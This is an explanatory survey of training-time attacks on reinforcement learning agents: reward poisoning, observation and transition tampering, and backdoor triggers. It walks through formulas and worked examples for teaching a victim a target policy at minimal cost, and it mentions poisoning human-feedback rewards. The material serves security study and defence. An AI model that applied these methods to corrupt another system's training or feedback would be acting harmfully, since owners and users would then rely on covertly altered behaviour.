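# Training-time adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents with discrete actions

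## What is a training-time attack, and what is a discrete action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers, recommendation systems and language models. In a training-time adversarial attack, someone alters the rewards, observations or other data that reach the agent while it is still learning, so that it learns behaviour its owner did not intend. The agent under attack is called the victim. A victim has a discrete action space if it chooses from a finite list of actions, such as left, right and wait, and a continuous action space if it outputs real numbers, such as motor torques. An attack may need to treat the two differently.

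### The basic terms, in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor with two cells and a charging dock beyond cell 2. At each step it observes its *state* (the cell it is in) and picks an *action*: left, right or wait. The environment then returns a numerical *reward* and moves the robot to its next state, which is called a *transition*. Entering the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Every other step gives a reward of 0, and moving left from cell 1 leaves the robot where it is, against a wall. In this example the state and action determine the next state, but in general they determine only the probability of each possible next state. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

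A *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π is a rule from states to actions, and the *value* V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from that state if it follows the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always go right", cell 2 has value 10 and cell 1 has value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows the policy. In cell 2, the Q-value is 10 for going right, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for waiting, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going left. An action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the state's value, so in cell 2 it is 0 for going right, −1 for waiting, and −1.9 for going left. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage.

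Now suppose an attacker subtracts 11 from the reward whenever the robot docks. Docking now gives a reward of −1 and staying out gives 0, so a robot that learns well from these rewards will never dock. The attack doesn't determine what the robot does instead, since waiting and moving between cells both give 0. To make the robot wait in cell 2, the attacker would also have to penalize moving left.

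### How learners pick an action

A value-based learner estimates Q-values and acts on them. The best-known deep version is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that it sometimes acts at random to explore, less often as training goes on. After each step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Choosing an action and updating the estimate both depend on finding the largest Q-value, which is easy when there are few actions to compare.

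*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of the security of these systems, describes the techniques that keep DQN stable. The agent stores past steps in a memory and trains on random batches from it, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the maximum in the formula above, and the algorithm clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1. The memory can help an attacker because the agent may train on a corrupted step many times, while clipping limits the weight of any single altered reward if the alteration happens before clipping. The attack experiments also use two refinements of DQN. Double DQN uses one network to select the best action and another to evaluate it, and dueling DQN splits the estimate into a state value and advantages.

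Continuous actions can't be listed and compared one by one, so deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor network that outputs an action and a critic network that estimates that action's Q-value. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. TD3 refines DDPG by training two critics, using the lower of their estimates, and updating the actor less often than the critics. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and adds a bonus for more random distributions.

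Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works with both discrete and continuous actions, because the policy's probability distribution can cover a list of buttons or a range of torques. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others, in limited steps. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that value-based methods generally do best with discrete actions, while policy-based methods suit continuous ones more naturally.

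### Training time and test time

A test-time attack manipulates the inputs to a trained policy without changing the policy itself. For example, the attacker alters some pixels of a game frame so that the network makes a move it would otherwise have avoided, and the network plays well again once the pixels are restored. A training-time attack changes what the agent learns, so the bad behaviour continues after the attack ends unless further training on unmanipulated data repairs it. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 conference tutorial from the German computer science institute MPI-SWS, defines such an attack as manipulating the agent's learning experience so that it learns a target policy, written π†. The attacker may also try to keep the manipulation small, but the definition doesn't require this. The action π†(s) that the target policy prescribes in state s is called the target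 action.

Corrupting training data is an older idea than reinforcement learning security, but the obvious method from supervised learning does not carry over to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, an attacker can replace the labels with the ones they want the model to learn. The tutorial shows that this also works on behaviour cloning, in which an agent copies demonstrations. The agent looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable by maximising the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded steps. If every recorded action is the one the target policy would take, the policy that fits the data best is the target policy.

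An agent that learns from reward uses the recorded action to track which action led to which outcome, not as the right answer to copy. Suppose the robot in cell 2 goes left and the attacker changes the recorded action to "wait". The robot then assigns a value of 8.1 to waiting, but still prefers going right, which has a value of 10. The attacker could instead relabel a successful docking as "wait", but this would influence the robot because of the 10 attached to the label. Attacks on this kind of learner mostly target the consequences it sees, because those drive its learning.

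### What the attacker can touch

Data passes between victim and environment several times in every step, and each passage is an opening:

- **Rewards.** Changing them is reward poisoning. In the 2018 survey's example, a self-driving car earns reward according to its distance from a destination, and an attacker spoofs the GPS signal that measures it. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point to systems that take rewards from human feedback, where a malicious user need only give false ratings.
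- **Executed actions.** The victim chooses left, the attacker sends right to the environment, and the victim credits the result to left.
- **Transitions.** The attacker changes the dynamics, so that the same action leads somewhere else.
- **Observations.** The true state stays as it was but the victim sees an altered version, as when someone shines a laser into a car's camera.
- **Stored data.** The attacker inserts invented steps into the victim's memory, or edits real ones. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, is open to the same tampering before training starts.

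The poisoned environment is the environment as the victim experiences it under any of these attacks. Wu and colleagues also count the policy itself as a target, but an attacker who can rewrite a network's weights doesn't need to manipulate its training.

Defenders of supervised models often look for a shift in the training data. Behzadan and Munir explain that this is harder in reinforcement learning because an exploring agent changes its own data as it learns, so a shift is normal.

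### Goals and knowledge

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the victim to perform badly. The crudest untargeted attack flips the sign of every reward. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes untargeted attacks on DQN, PPO and SAC agents, among others, that corrupt the rewards on a small fraction of training steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the victim to learn a particular policy. The tutorial treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one in which any policy with a low enough value counts as the target. A backdoor is a targeted attack whose target policy behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. In the tutorial's example, the trigger is a sticker in the scene that makes a car accelerate hard.

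Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and the environment's dynamics, and may also be able to read the victim's current Q-values. A black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the dynamics. Many results fall between these, assuming an attacker who knows the environment perfectly but nothing about the learner. Xu and Singh's black-box attacker does not know the algorithm, the network, the transition function or the reward function, but does know which states and actions are possible, and sees every state, action and reward during training. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learner and provably comes close to the best white-box attack.

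### An early attack on DQN

The first training-time attacks on deep reinforcement learning altered the agent's observations. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN agent that was learning the video game Pong with three actions: up, down and stand still. Their attacker could change pixels but not the score, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

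The attacker first trained a separate agent to lose by rewarding it with the negative of the score. This agent's policy served as the target policy. The attacker also trained a replica of the victim's network on the same observations. At each step, the attacker took the target policy's action and searched for a small change to the next frame that would make it the replica's top-ranked action. The victim then received the altered frame. The attack relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a neural network produce the wrong output, and on their tendency to work on other networks too. Over 70% of the perturbations in this study also affected a second network. A finite action list helps the attacker, because pushing one of three outputs to the top is the same problem as making an image classifier choose the wrong class.

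The victim's score soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. This is good evidence of harm, but weaker evidence that the victim had learned the target policy, because a confused victim would also lose at Pong. Since the altered frames kept coming, some of the losses may have come from test-time fooling rather than learning. In their survey a year later, Behzadan and Munir could list only three papers with training-time attacks. Reward poisoning, which has drawn much of the later work, exploits the way the agent explores, as Xu and Singh put it, and does not depend on blind spots in the victim's vision.

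### The test tasks

The same few simulated tasks recur in the experiments. Most come with Gymnasium, a standard software library maintained by the Farama Foundation. The actions and rewards in the table come from the foundation's documentation pages for *Mountain Car*, *Acrobot*, *Cart Pole*, *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper* and *Walker2D*. The Atari action count comes from the *Atari* page in the documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor.

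| Task | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: rock a weak car up a hill | 3: accelerate left, coast, accelerate right | −1 per step until the car reaches the flag |
| Acrobot: swing a two-link arm up to a set height | 3: torque of −1, 0 or 1 | −1 per step, 0 on reaching the height |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 2: push left, push right | +1 per step until the pole tips or the cart leaves the track |
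| Atari games | up to 18 joystick and button combinations, fewer in most games | depends on the game, usually points scored |
| HalfCheetah: make a two-legged robot run | 6 torques, each from −1 to 1 | forward speed minus a charge for large torques |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop | 3 torques, each from −1 to 1 | +1 per step while upright, plus forward speed, minus a small torque charge |
| Walker2d: make a two-legged robot walk | 6 torques, each from −1 to 1 | same form as Hopper |

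### Three questions about discrete actions

An attack that works on torques may not work on a list of buttons, or the reverse. The published experiments make this hard to judge because researchers have tended to use different algorithms for the two kinds of task. According to *CALE* (2024), which introduces a continuous-action version of the Atari games, the discrete joystick drew researchers who work on Q-learning, while those who work on actor-critic methods mostly went to simulated robots. Xu and Singh's main experiments follow this pattern, with double dueling DQN on MountainCar and TD3 on HalfCheetah. If an attack does better on one than on the other, the cause could be the actions, the learner or the task. A cleaner comparison is possible in principle, since Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* controls the same car with a single real number between −1 and 1.

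Discrete actions also differ from continuous ones in how the distance between them is measured. Two torques can be nearly equal, so an attacker can reward an action close to the target. For discrete actions, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) uses a distance of 0 if two actions are the same and 1 if they are not, which discards any order among the actions. In MountainCar, accelerating left is physically twice as far from accelerating right as it is from coasting, but the 0/1 distance puts all three actions equally far apart. The Atari actions "up" and "up and fire" differ by only one button, but their distance is still 1. The choice of distance matters because the size of the penalty depends on it in some attacks, including the paper's adaptive target attack.

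Finally, target policies differ in expertise, that is, how well they perform on the victim's original task. An attacker may well prefer a skilled target, since a victim that scores well arouses less suspicion while doing what the attacker wants. Experimenters usually grade targets as random, medium or expert. In the corridor, the expert target, "always go right", needs no attack, whereas "wait in cell 2" needs a penalty of more than 10 on docking. This suggests that skilled policies need smaller attacks, but the corridor has only two cells, and any policy in it is easy to learn. On a harder task, the victim also has to find the expert's action in each state within the available training time.

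## Why can altered rewards teach an agent any policy?

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the rewards and the optimal Q-values determine each other. An attacker can therefore choose Q-values that favour the target policy, then calculate the rewards that produce them.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

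Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and E averages over the possible next states s′. For any given rewards, exactly one table of Q-values satisfies the equation. If two different tables go into the right-hand side, the tables that come out differ by at most γ times as much, so repeating the calculation brings every starting table to the same answer. Moving one term across gives the reverse calculation:

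R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, proved this one-to-one correspondence and used it to show that suitable rewards exist for any target policy. They set the Q-value of the target action in each state to a positive margin m and the Q-value of every other action to 0. The highest Q-value in every state is then m, so the formula gives a reward of (1 − γ)m for each target action and −γm for every other action.

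According to researchers at MPI-SWS, this result requires that the attacker can change rewards by any amount and that the rewards can depend on the action as well as the state. Without the second condition, two actions that lead to the same state would always have the same value.

To change the policy, an attacker has to change the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Some changes to the rewards don't do this. The standard form of reward shaping, which engineers often use to speed up learning, shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

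### A worked example

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a chain of five states: cells 1 to 4, and a goal to the right of cell 4 that ends the episode. The agent can move left or right, but a wall stops it from moving left out of cell 1. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the last step gives 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to go right in every cell.

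Suppose the attacker wants the victim to go left everywhere. Ma and colleagues' construction with m = 1 gives the rewards in the last two columns.

| Cell | Original Q, left | Original Q, right | Poisoned reward, left | Poisoned reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.539 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.710 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.900 | 0.1 | 0 |

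Going left forever now earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. Going right once from cell 2 and then returning to the policy earns −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. In cell 4, going right ends the episode, so a reward of 0 gives it a Q-value of 0. In every cell, the Q-value of going left is therefore exactly 1 higher than that of going right.

This construction ignores the original rewards, so it usually changes more than necessary. Zhang and colleagues' target policy, for example, is to go left in cell 1 and right everywhere else. The attacker can teach it by raising only the reward for going left in cell 1, from −0.1 to just above 0.0385. Staying at the wall is then worth slightly more than 0.385, the value of walking to the goal.

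### Poisoning a fixed dataset

Ma and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the rewards that would teach a chosen policy to a victim that learns from a recorded dataset. The victim estimates the transition probabilities by counting and each reward by averaging, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker knows this procedure and can edit only the recorded rewards. The dataset must contain every action in every state at least once.

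Finding the smallest edit is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve exactly. In a simple example, an agent in either of two states can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. To teach the agent always to move, with a margin of 1, the best attack swaps the two rewards, which also swaps the Q-values.

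How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how bad the target policy looks in the clean data. Let G be the margin plus the largest amount, over all states, by which the best other action beats the target action. If the attacker keeps the largest change to any one reward as small as possible, that change is between (1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2. In the two-state example G is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the change needed is 1. The bounds are loose, but the attacker can calculate them from the clean data before changing anything.

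The edits can be small compared with the original rewards. Ma and colleagues attacked an agent in a maze with two goals. The agent would normally take the short path to the goal with the smaller reward, but the edits redirected it to the more distant goal with the larger reward. Treated as vectors, the edits had a length of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. This case was favourable to the attacker because the target policy was already a reasonable one.

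### The cheapest change while the victim learns

An attacker who alters rewards during training may have to do so at every step. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) studied reward changes by an attacker who knows the environment's rewards and transitions but not the victim's algorithm. They also studied changes to the transitions, which are not always enough to teach the agent the target policy.

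The target policy has to outperform every other policy, and with 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to compare the target with its neighbours, which in this case are the 100 policies that differ from it in one state. Finding the smallest reward change then becomes a convex problem that always has a solution.

They also bounded how much the attacker must change the rewards. Let χ be the largest penalty needed by an attacker who can only lower the rewards of non-target actions. In the attack that changes rewards the least, the largest change is at most χ and at least κχ/2, where κ measures how much the possible next states overlap for the two most dissimilar state-action pairs. In their four-state test chain, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state, so κ is 0.1 and the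 upper bound is 20 times the lower one. If every move had a certain outcome, κ would be 0 and the lower bound would be uninformative. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers discounted rewards, where a lower bound proportional to 1 − γ (γ is the discount factor) remains informative even when outcomes are certain.

The change with the smallest size isn't always the cheapest to maintain. In Zhang and colleagues' chain, raising the reward for going left in cell 1 takes a change of only about 0.139. But a victim that has learned the target policy stays at the wall once it gets there, and the attacker must alter its reward at every step. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards for target actions alone and penalise only the others. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* gives the smallest penalty that works:

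penalty(s, a) = max(0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + m/μ(s))

Q† and V† are the values of the target policy under the original rewards. Their difference is the advantage of the non-target action, which the penalty must cancel. The last term secures the margin m, which here is the target policy's lead in overall score. μ(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s if it takes action a there and follows the target policy elsewhere, so rarely visited states need larger penalties.

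This formula gives the penalty of more than 10 in the two-cell corridor, where docking is worth 10 and waiting forever is worth 0. In the chain, going left at the wall forever is worth −1 and going right from cell 1 is worth 0.385, so the penalty must exceed 1.385. That is ten times the change to the target action's reward, but the attacker applies it only when the victim goes right in cell 1.

How often the victim departs from the target policy depends on its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps off target and the average attack cost per step both shrink towards zero. In simulations on the four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found that both quantities fell, but the total cost kept growing in proportion to time when the attack also altered rewards for target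 actions. In the extended version, they also tested a Q-learning victim that never stopped exploring, and its share of steps off target and average attack cost levelled off.

### Limits on the size of each change

A victim's owner may notice or clip large rewards, so Zhang and colleagues let their attacker change the reward at each step by at most B. The victim is a Q-learner that stores its Q-values in a table, and the attacker knows the environment and can read the table.

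If the attacker adds B to every reward, every Q-value eventually rises by B + γB + γ²B + …, which equals B/(1 − γ). Subtracting B lowers every Q-value by the same amount. Any other attack within the limit leaves the Q-values between these extremes. The target action's Q-value can therefore rise by at most B/(1 − γ) and its rival's can fall by at most the same amount, so no attack can close a gap between them larger than 2B/(1 − γ). The first two thresholds in the table follow from this.

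| Threshold | How to calculate it | In the chain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap in any state between the best and second-best actions | 0.0069 | Below it, the victim still learns the optimal policy |
| B₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap in any state between the best action and the target action | 0.0069 | Below it, the victim ends up off target in at least one state |
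| B₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × the same gap as for B₂ | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed attack succeeds |
| B₄ | by simulation | 1 | Above it, an attack that reacts to the learner succeeds quickly |

The gap between right and left in cell 1 is 0.385 − 0.247, or about 0.139. It is the smallest gap in the chain and the only one the attacker has to close, so B₁ and B₂ are equal.

For B₃, Zhang and colleagues built an attack from the reward formula. The attack raises the Q-value of each target action by B/(1 + γ) and lowers the others by the same amount. In the formula, the reward depends on one Q-value directly and on another multiplied by γ, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ) × B/(1 + γ) = B. A target action ends up with the highest Q-value in its state if it originally trailed the best action by less than 2B/(1 + γ).

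B₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times B₂, which is 19 times at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. For values of B between B₂ and B₃, the theory doesn't determine whether an attack can succeed. Attacks on the chain still worked at B = 0.1, so B₃ is sufficient but not necessary. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recovers B₃ as a special case of a more general test, which also identifies environments where no low-budget attack exists.

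### Why reacting to the learner saves time

A fixed attack changes the reward for a given state and action in the same way throughout training. It can be slow because the victim has to visit a state before it can learn there. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the chain, each episode starts in cell 4, next to the goal. A victim that has already learned to go right in cells 2 to 4 reaches cell 1 only through a run of random moves. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it goes left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95. Each extra cell multiplies the expected wait by about 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

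The adaptive attack uses the victim's Q-table to steer the victim to the states where it needs to learn. It begins with the target state farthest from the start, temporarily rewards the victim for going there, and teaches it the target action when it arrives. It then repeats this for the next-farthest state without undoing what the victim has learned. In the chain, the attack first draws the victim left to cell 1, then teaches it to go right in cells 2, 3 and 4.

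The attacker can quickly teach the agent a desired action in one state because they know its update rule. They can use the rule to calculate a reward that will rank a desired action highest after the next update, or move an unwanted action below a desired one. If the agent never explores at random and has k actions, this takes at most k − 1 visits to the state. The argument requires a finite number of actions, since the attacker may have to demote the wrong actions one at a time.

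In 100,000 steps on the chain, the victim's Q-table did not match the target policy for an average of about 30 steps under the adaptive attack with a limit of B = 1, and about 9,430 steps under the fixed attack with B = 0.2. The limits differ, but raising the limit helped fixed attacks only slightly. At B = 0.1, the adaptive attack no longer had an advantage.

The proof of polynomial time holds under narrower conditions than the headline result suggests, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of states in which the attacker cares about the action. For the bound to stay polynomial, that number can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the total number of states. In simulations on chains of 3 to 12 states, the adaptive attack's time grew linearly even though the target policy specified an action in every state, while the time of the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially.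 Zhang and colleagues proved only an upper bound on the time that fixed attacks need in general, so the evidence that they can be this slow comes from the chain simulations.

A fixed attack still has the advantage of working on any victim that learns well from its rewards, whereas the adaptive attack needs access to the victim's Q-table. According to MPI-SWS, rewards that shift during training may also be easier to detect.

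### What the theory requires

These results treat each state and action as a separate entry in a table, and most assume that the attacker knows the transition probabilities. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) argues that an attacker could plausibly know these probabilities for a small table, but that they are hard to obtain in large environments and modern deep reinforcement learning.

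The black-box attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* removes this assumption by attacking a long series of learners in the same environment and using the early ones to explore it. The early learners receive random rewards of 0 or 1. Since no action stands out, an efficient learner has to keep trying all of them, and the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. The attacker then gives later learners penalties large enough to work in every environment consistent with those records. The method still needs finite lists of states and actions, and it assumes that every policy visits every state. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists five attacks, published between 2021 and 2025, that learn from interaction instead of knowing the dynamics in advance.

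Deep networks also make the attack harder, even when the agent has few actions. An attacker can't calculate a separate penalty for every possible screen of an Atari game, and altering the reward in one state also shifts the network's estimates for others. An adaptive attacker would need to track the network's weights and the agent's memory of past steps. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN agent on CartPole, they froze every layer except the last to keep this manageable. Their attack lowered the agent's score faster than subtracting a constant 1.1 from every reward, but it was untargeted, so it doesn't show that the method can teach a deep network a chosen policy.

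With continuous actions, an attacker may be unable to teach some policies. Ma and colleagues also attacked a controller that assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic loss. Such a controller can only learn a linear rule from states to actions, and the attacker can't teach it every linear rule. Within those limits, small edits to 400 recorded rewards sent a simulated vehicle to a destination the attacker chose.

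The margin is a problem for more general learners with continuous actions. The construction requires the target action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by at least m, but a neural network gives nearly equal Q-values to nearly equal torques. A victim that samples its torques from a continuous distribution will also almost never choose the target torque exactly. Penalizing every action except the target would therefore penalize the victim on practically every step, without indicating whether it was close.

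## How does one reward attack serve both continuous and discrete actions?

An attacker can get around the problem with continuous actions by making the penalty grow with the distance from the target action. Xu and Singh built their adaptive target attack on this idea in a 2023 preprint, and a journal published it under a new title in 2025. One formula covers both kinds of action:

poisoned reward = R(s, a) − Δ · d(a, π†(s))

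R(s, a) is the true reward, Δ is the penalty size, and d is the action distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With discrete actions, d is the 0/1 distance, so every mistake gets the same penalty. With continuous actions, d is the straight-line distance between the two actions, divided by the largest distance between any two available actions.

In MountainCar, every step gives a reward of −1. If the target action is to coast and Δ is 3, coasting still gives −1 and accelerating in either direction gives −4. In HalfCheetah, an action consists of six torques from −1 to 1, so the largest possible distance between two actions is √24, or about 4.9. With Δ = 50, the penalty is 12.5 if the victim misses all six target torques by 0.5, and 2.5 if it misses them by 0.1. The penalty therefore shrinks as the victim's action gets closer to the target, even if the victim never matches it exactly.

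The attacker doesn't need to know R, because the amount to subtract depends only on the state, the victim's action and the target policy. They run the target policy on each state, measure the distance between its action and the victim's, and subtract the penalty. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker calculates a separate penalty for each state and action, but this attacker has to choose a single Δ large enough for the most difficult state, which makes the penalty larger than necessary in most of the others.

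The name "adaptive target attack" is misleading. The attack does not react to what the victim has learned, so it is a fixed attack by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

### The untargeted forerunner

The approach comes from the untargeted attacks that Xu and colleagues published in 2022. Their attacker chooses an altered reward function before training and uses it throughout. The attacker can then predict roughly what any competent learner will learn, even without knowing the learner's algorithm.

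Xu and colleagues followed two principles to keep the number of altered rewards low. The best policies in the poisoned environment should perform badly in the real one, and the attack should leave rewards unchanged for the actions those policies take. The victim will take these actions most of the time, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward.

Xu and colleagues built two attacks on these principles, and both start from a randomly generated policy. The action evasion attack penalizes the victim when its action is close to that policy's action. In a maze where only one turn at each junction leads to the exit, this is likely to steer the victim away from the correct turn at some junction. In an open room the victim can take a detour, so they also designed the action inducing attack, which penalizes every action that is *not* close to the random policy's and so teaches the victim to wander.

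With discrete actions, "close" can only mean "identical", so the action inducing attack penalizes every action except one. This makes it the same as the adaptive target attack with a random target policy. Xu and colleagues nevertheless said their attacks couldn't induce target policies, and measured only how far the victim's performance fell. For discrete actions, the 2023 preprint mainly added the analysis and the tests with chosen targets. For continuous actions, it also changed the penalty from a step to one that varies gradually with distance from the target action.

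The 2022 experiments covered eight tasks and six learning algorithms. On Hopper, the best policy that a TD3 agent learned without an attack scored about 3,500. When the attacker could alter the reward on 1% of steps, by 25 each time, the best policy scored 159 on average under action evasion and 963 under action inducing. Altering rewards at random moments had almost no effect (3,482), and flipping the sign of the reward on 1% of steps did little more (3,157). Action evasion and action inducing changed few rewards, but the changes were large, since even a very good Hopper policy earns only about 4 per step. These two attacks failed in a few cases, such as against a dueling DQN agent on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task.

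### What the analysis assumes about the learner

Xu and Singh assume that an efficient learner mostly takes optimal or nearly optimal actions while it trains. More precisely, for some set of "feasible" environments, the average distance between the learner's actions and the optimal actions over T training steps is at most δ, with probability at least 1 − p. Both δ and p should be much smaller than 1.

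This is a demanding assumption because the average includes early training, before the learner has learned anything, so it must find the right actions quickly. Exploration also limits how small δ can be. A learner that chooses at random among three actions on 10% of steps will take a non-optimal action on about 6.7% of steps, however well it has learned.

The assumption is also about actions, whereas learning algorithms are designed to maximize reward. If the choice of action makes little difference in many states, an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward while often acting differently from a given optimal policy. In CartPole, which has only two actions, an unattacked agent's actions differed from an expert policy's on 44% of training steps. The attack makes the assumption more plausible than it is on the original task, because it immediately penalizes every departure from the target policy.

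### Three conditions and three bounds

Xu and Singh's main theorem applies to any attack whose poisoned environment meets these conditions:

1. The environment is feasible, so that the assumption about efficient learners holds in it.
2. The target policy is the optimal policy in it.
3. In every state, the attack changes the reward for an action a by at most Δ · d(a, π†(s)). It therefore leaves the reward for the target action unchanged.

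The theorem then bounds the mismatch ε, the per-step limit B and the total cost C:

ε ≤ δ + p,  B = Δ,  C ≤ (δ + p)TΔ

The proof starts from the first condition, under which the victim's average distance from the optimal actions is at most δ, except in a fraction p of cases. By the second condition, the optimal actions are the target actions. No single distance exceeds 1, so the average distance in the exceptional cases can't either, and the expected mismatch is at most δ + p. No change to a reward exceeds Δ, also because no distance exceeds 1. The distances over T steps add up to at most (δ + p)T on average, so by the third condition the changes to the rewards add up to at most Δ(δ + p)T on average.

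For example, suppose δ = 0.08, p = 0.01 and Δ = 3, and training lasts 240,000 steps. The victim then departs from a discrete target policy on at most 9% of steps on average, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 64,800 in total, or 0.27 per step.

For the adaptive target attack, each change to the reward equals Δ times the distance, so the cost is exactly C = ΔTε. Low cost and low mismatch are therefore not separate achievements, because multiplying the measured mismatch ε by ΔT gives the cost.

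The total change to the rewards stays small only if the victim gathers its own data, because in a fixed dataset the share of non-target actions stays the same whatever the agent learns. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) proposed a different method for fixed datasets, the policy contrast attack, in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the proof takes for granted

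The adaptive target attack meets the third condition by design. Whether it meets the second depends on Δ. The penalty has to cancel any advantage that another action has over the target action, which requires

Δ ≥ (Q†(s, a) − V†(s)) / d(a, π†(s))

for every state s and every non-target action a, where Q† and V† are again the target policy's values under the original rewards. With discrete actions the distance is 1, so Δ has to match the largest of these advantages. With continuous actions the distance can be tiny, so the advantage of nearby actions has to shrink along with it. A black-box attacker knows neither Q† nor V†, and can only guess a Δ that is large enough.

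Xu and Singh assume, without proof, that the adaptive target attack always meets the first condition, that the poisoned environment is feasible. They give informal reasons for this assumption. With discrete actions, every wrong choice brings an immediate penalty, so the victim doesn't have to trace a bad outcome back to an earlier mistake. With continuous actions, the penalty shrinks smoothly as the action gets closer to the target. They also point to their experiments, in which the victims' actions moved towards the target policy.

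These are good reasons to think that the penalties are easy to learn from. They don't show that δ and p are small for a particular task and target policy, and the attacker can't calculate either before training starts. The bounds therefore explain why the attack is efficient when it works, but the attacker can't use them to predict whether it will work or how much corruption it will need.

A second theorem compares the attack with its alternatives. Among all attacks that meet the three conditions with the same Δ, the adaptive target attack creates the largest gap in total reward between the target policy and its closest rival. The reason is that the third condition caps the penalty for each action, and this attack always charges the full amount. (One inequality in the preprint's proof points the wrong way, but the next step uses it correctly.)

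The comparison leaves out attacks that also raise the reward for target actions. Xu and colleagues had already noted that an attacker who raises those rewards can use a smaller per-step limit but must alter many more steps. The abstract of Xu and Singh's journal version describes the attack as requiring "a minimal per-step perturbation", but this too refers to attacks within their framework. A larger gap in total reward also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn faster.

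### Two simpler attacks

No existing attack met Xu and Singh's black-box conditions, so they designed two for comparison. Each differs from the adaptive target attack in one way.

| Attack | Target action | Other actions | Result without a cap on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive target | unchanged | −Δ times the distance | low mismatch at low cost |
| Greedy target (discrete only) | +Δ | −Δ | similar mismatch, much higher cost |
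| Neighbourhood target (continuous only) | unchanged | −Δ if farther than r from the target, otherwise unchanged | higher mismatch and higher cost |

The greedy attack rewards the victim for every target action as well as penalizing the others, which makes the gap between them 2Δ instead of Δ. But it alters the reward on every step, so the total change to the rewards is ΔT however well the victim learns.

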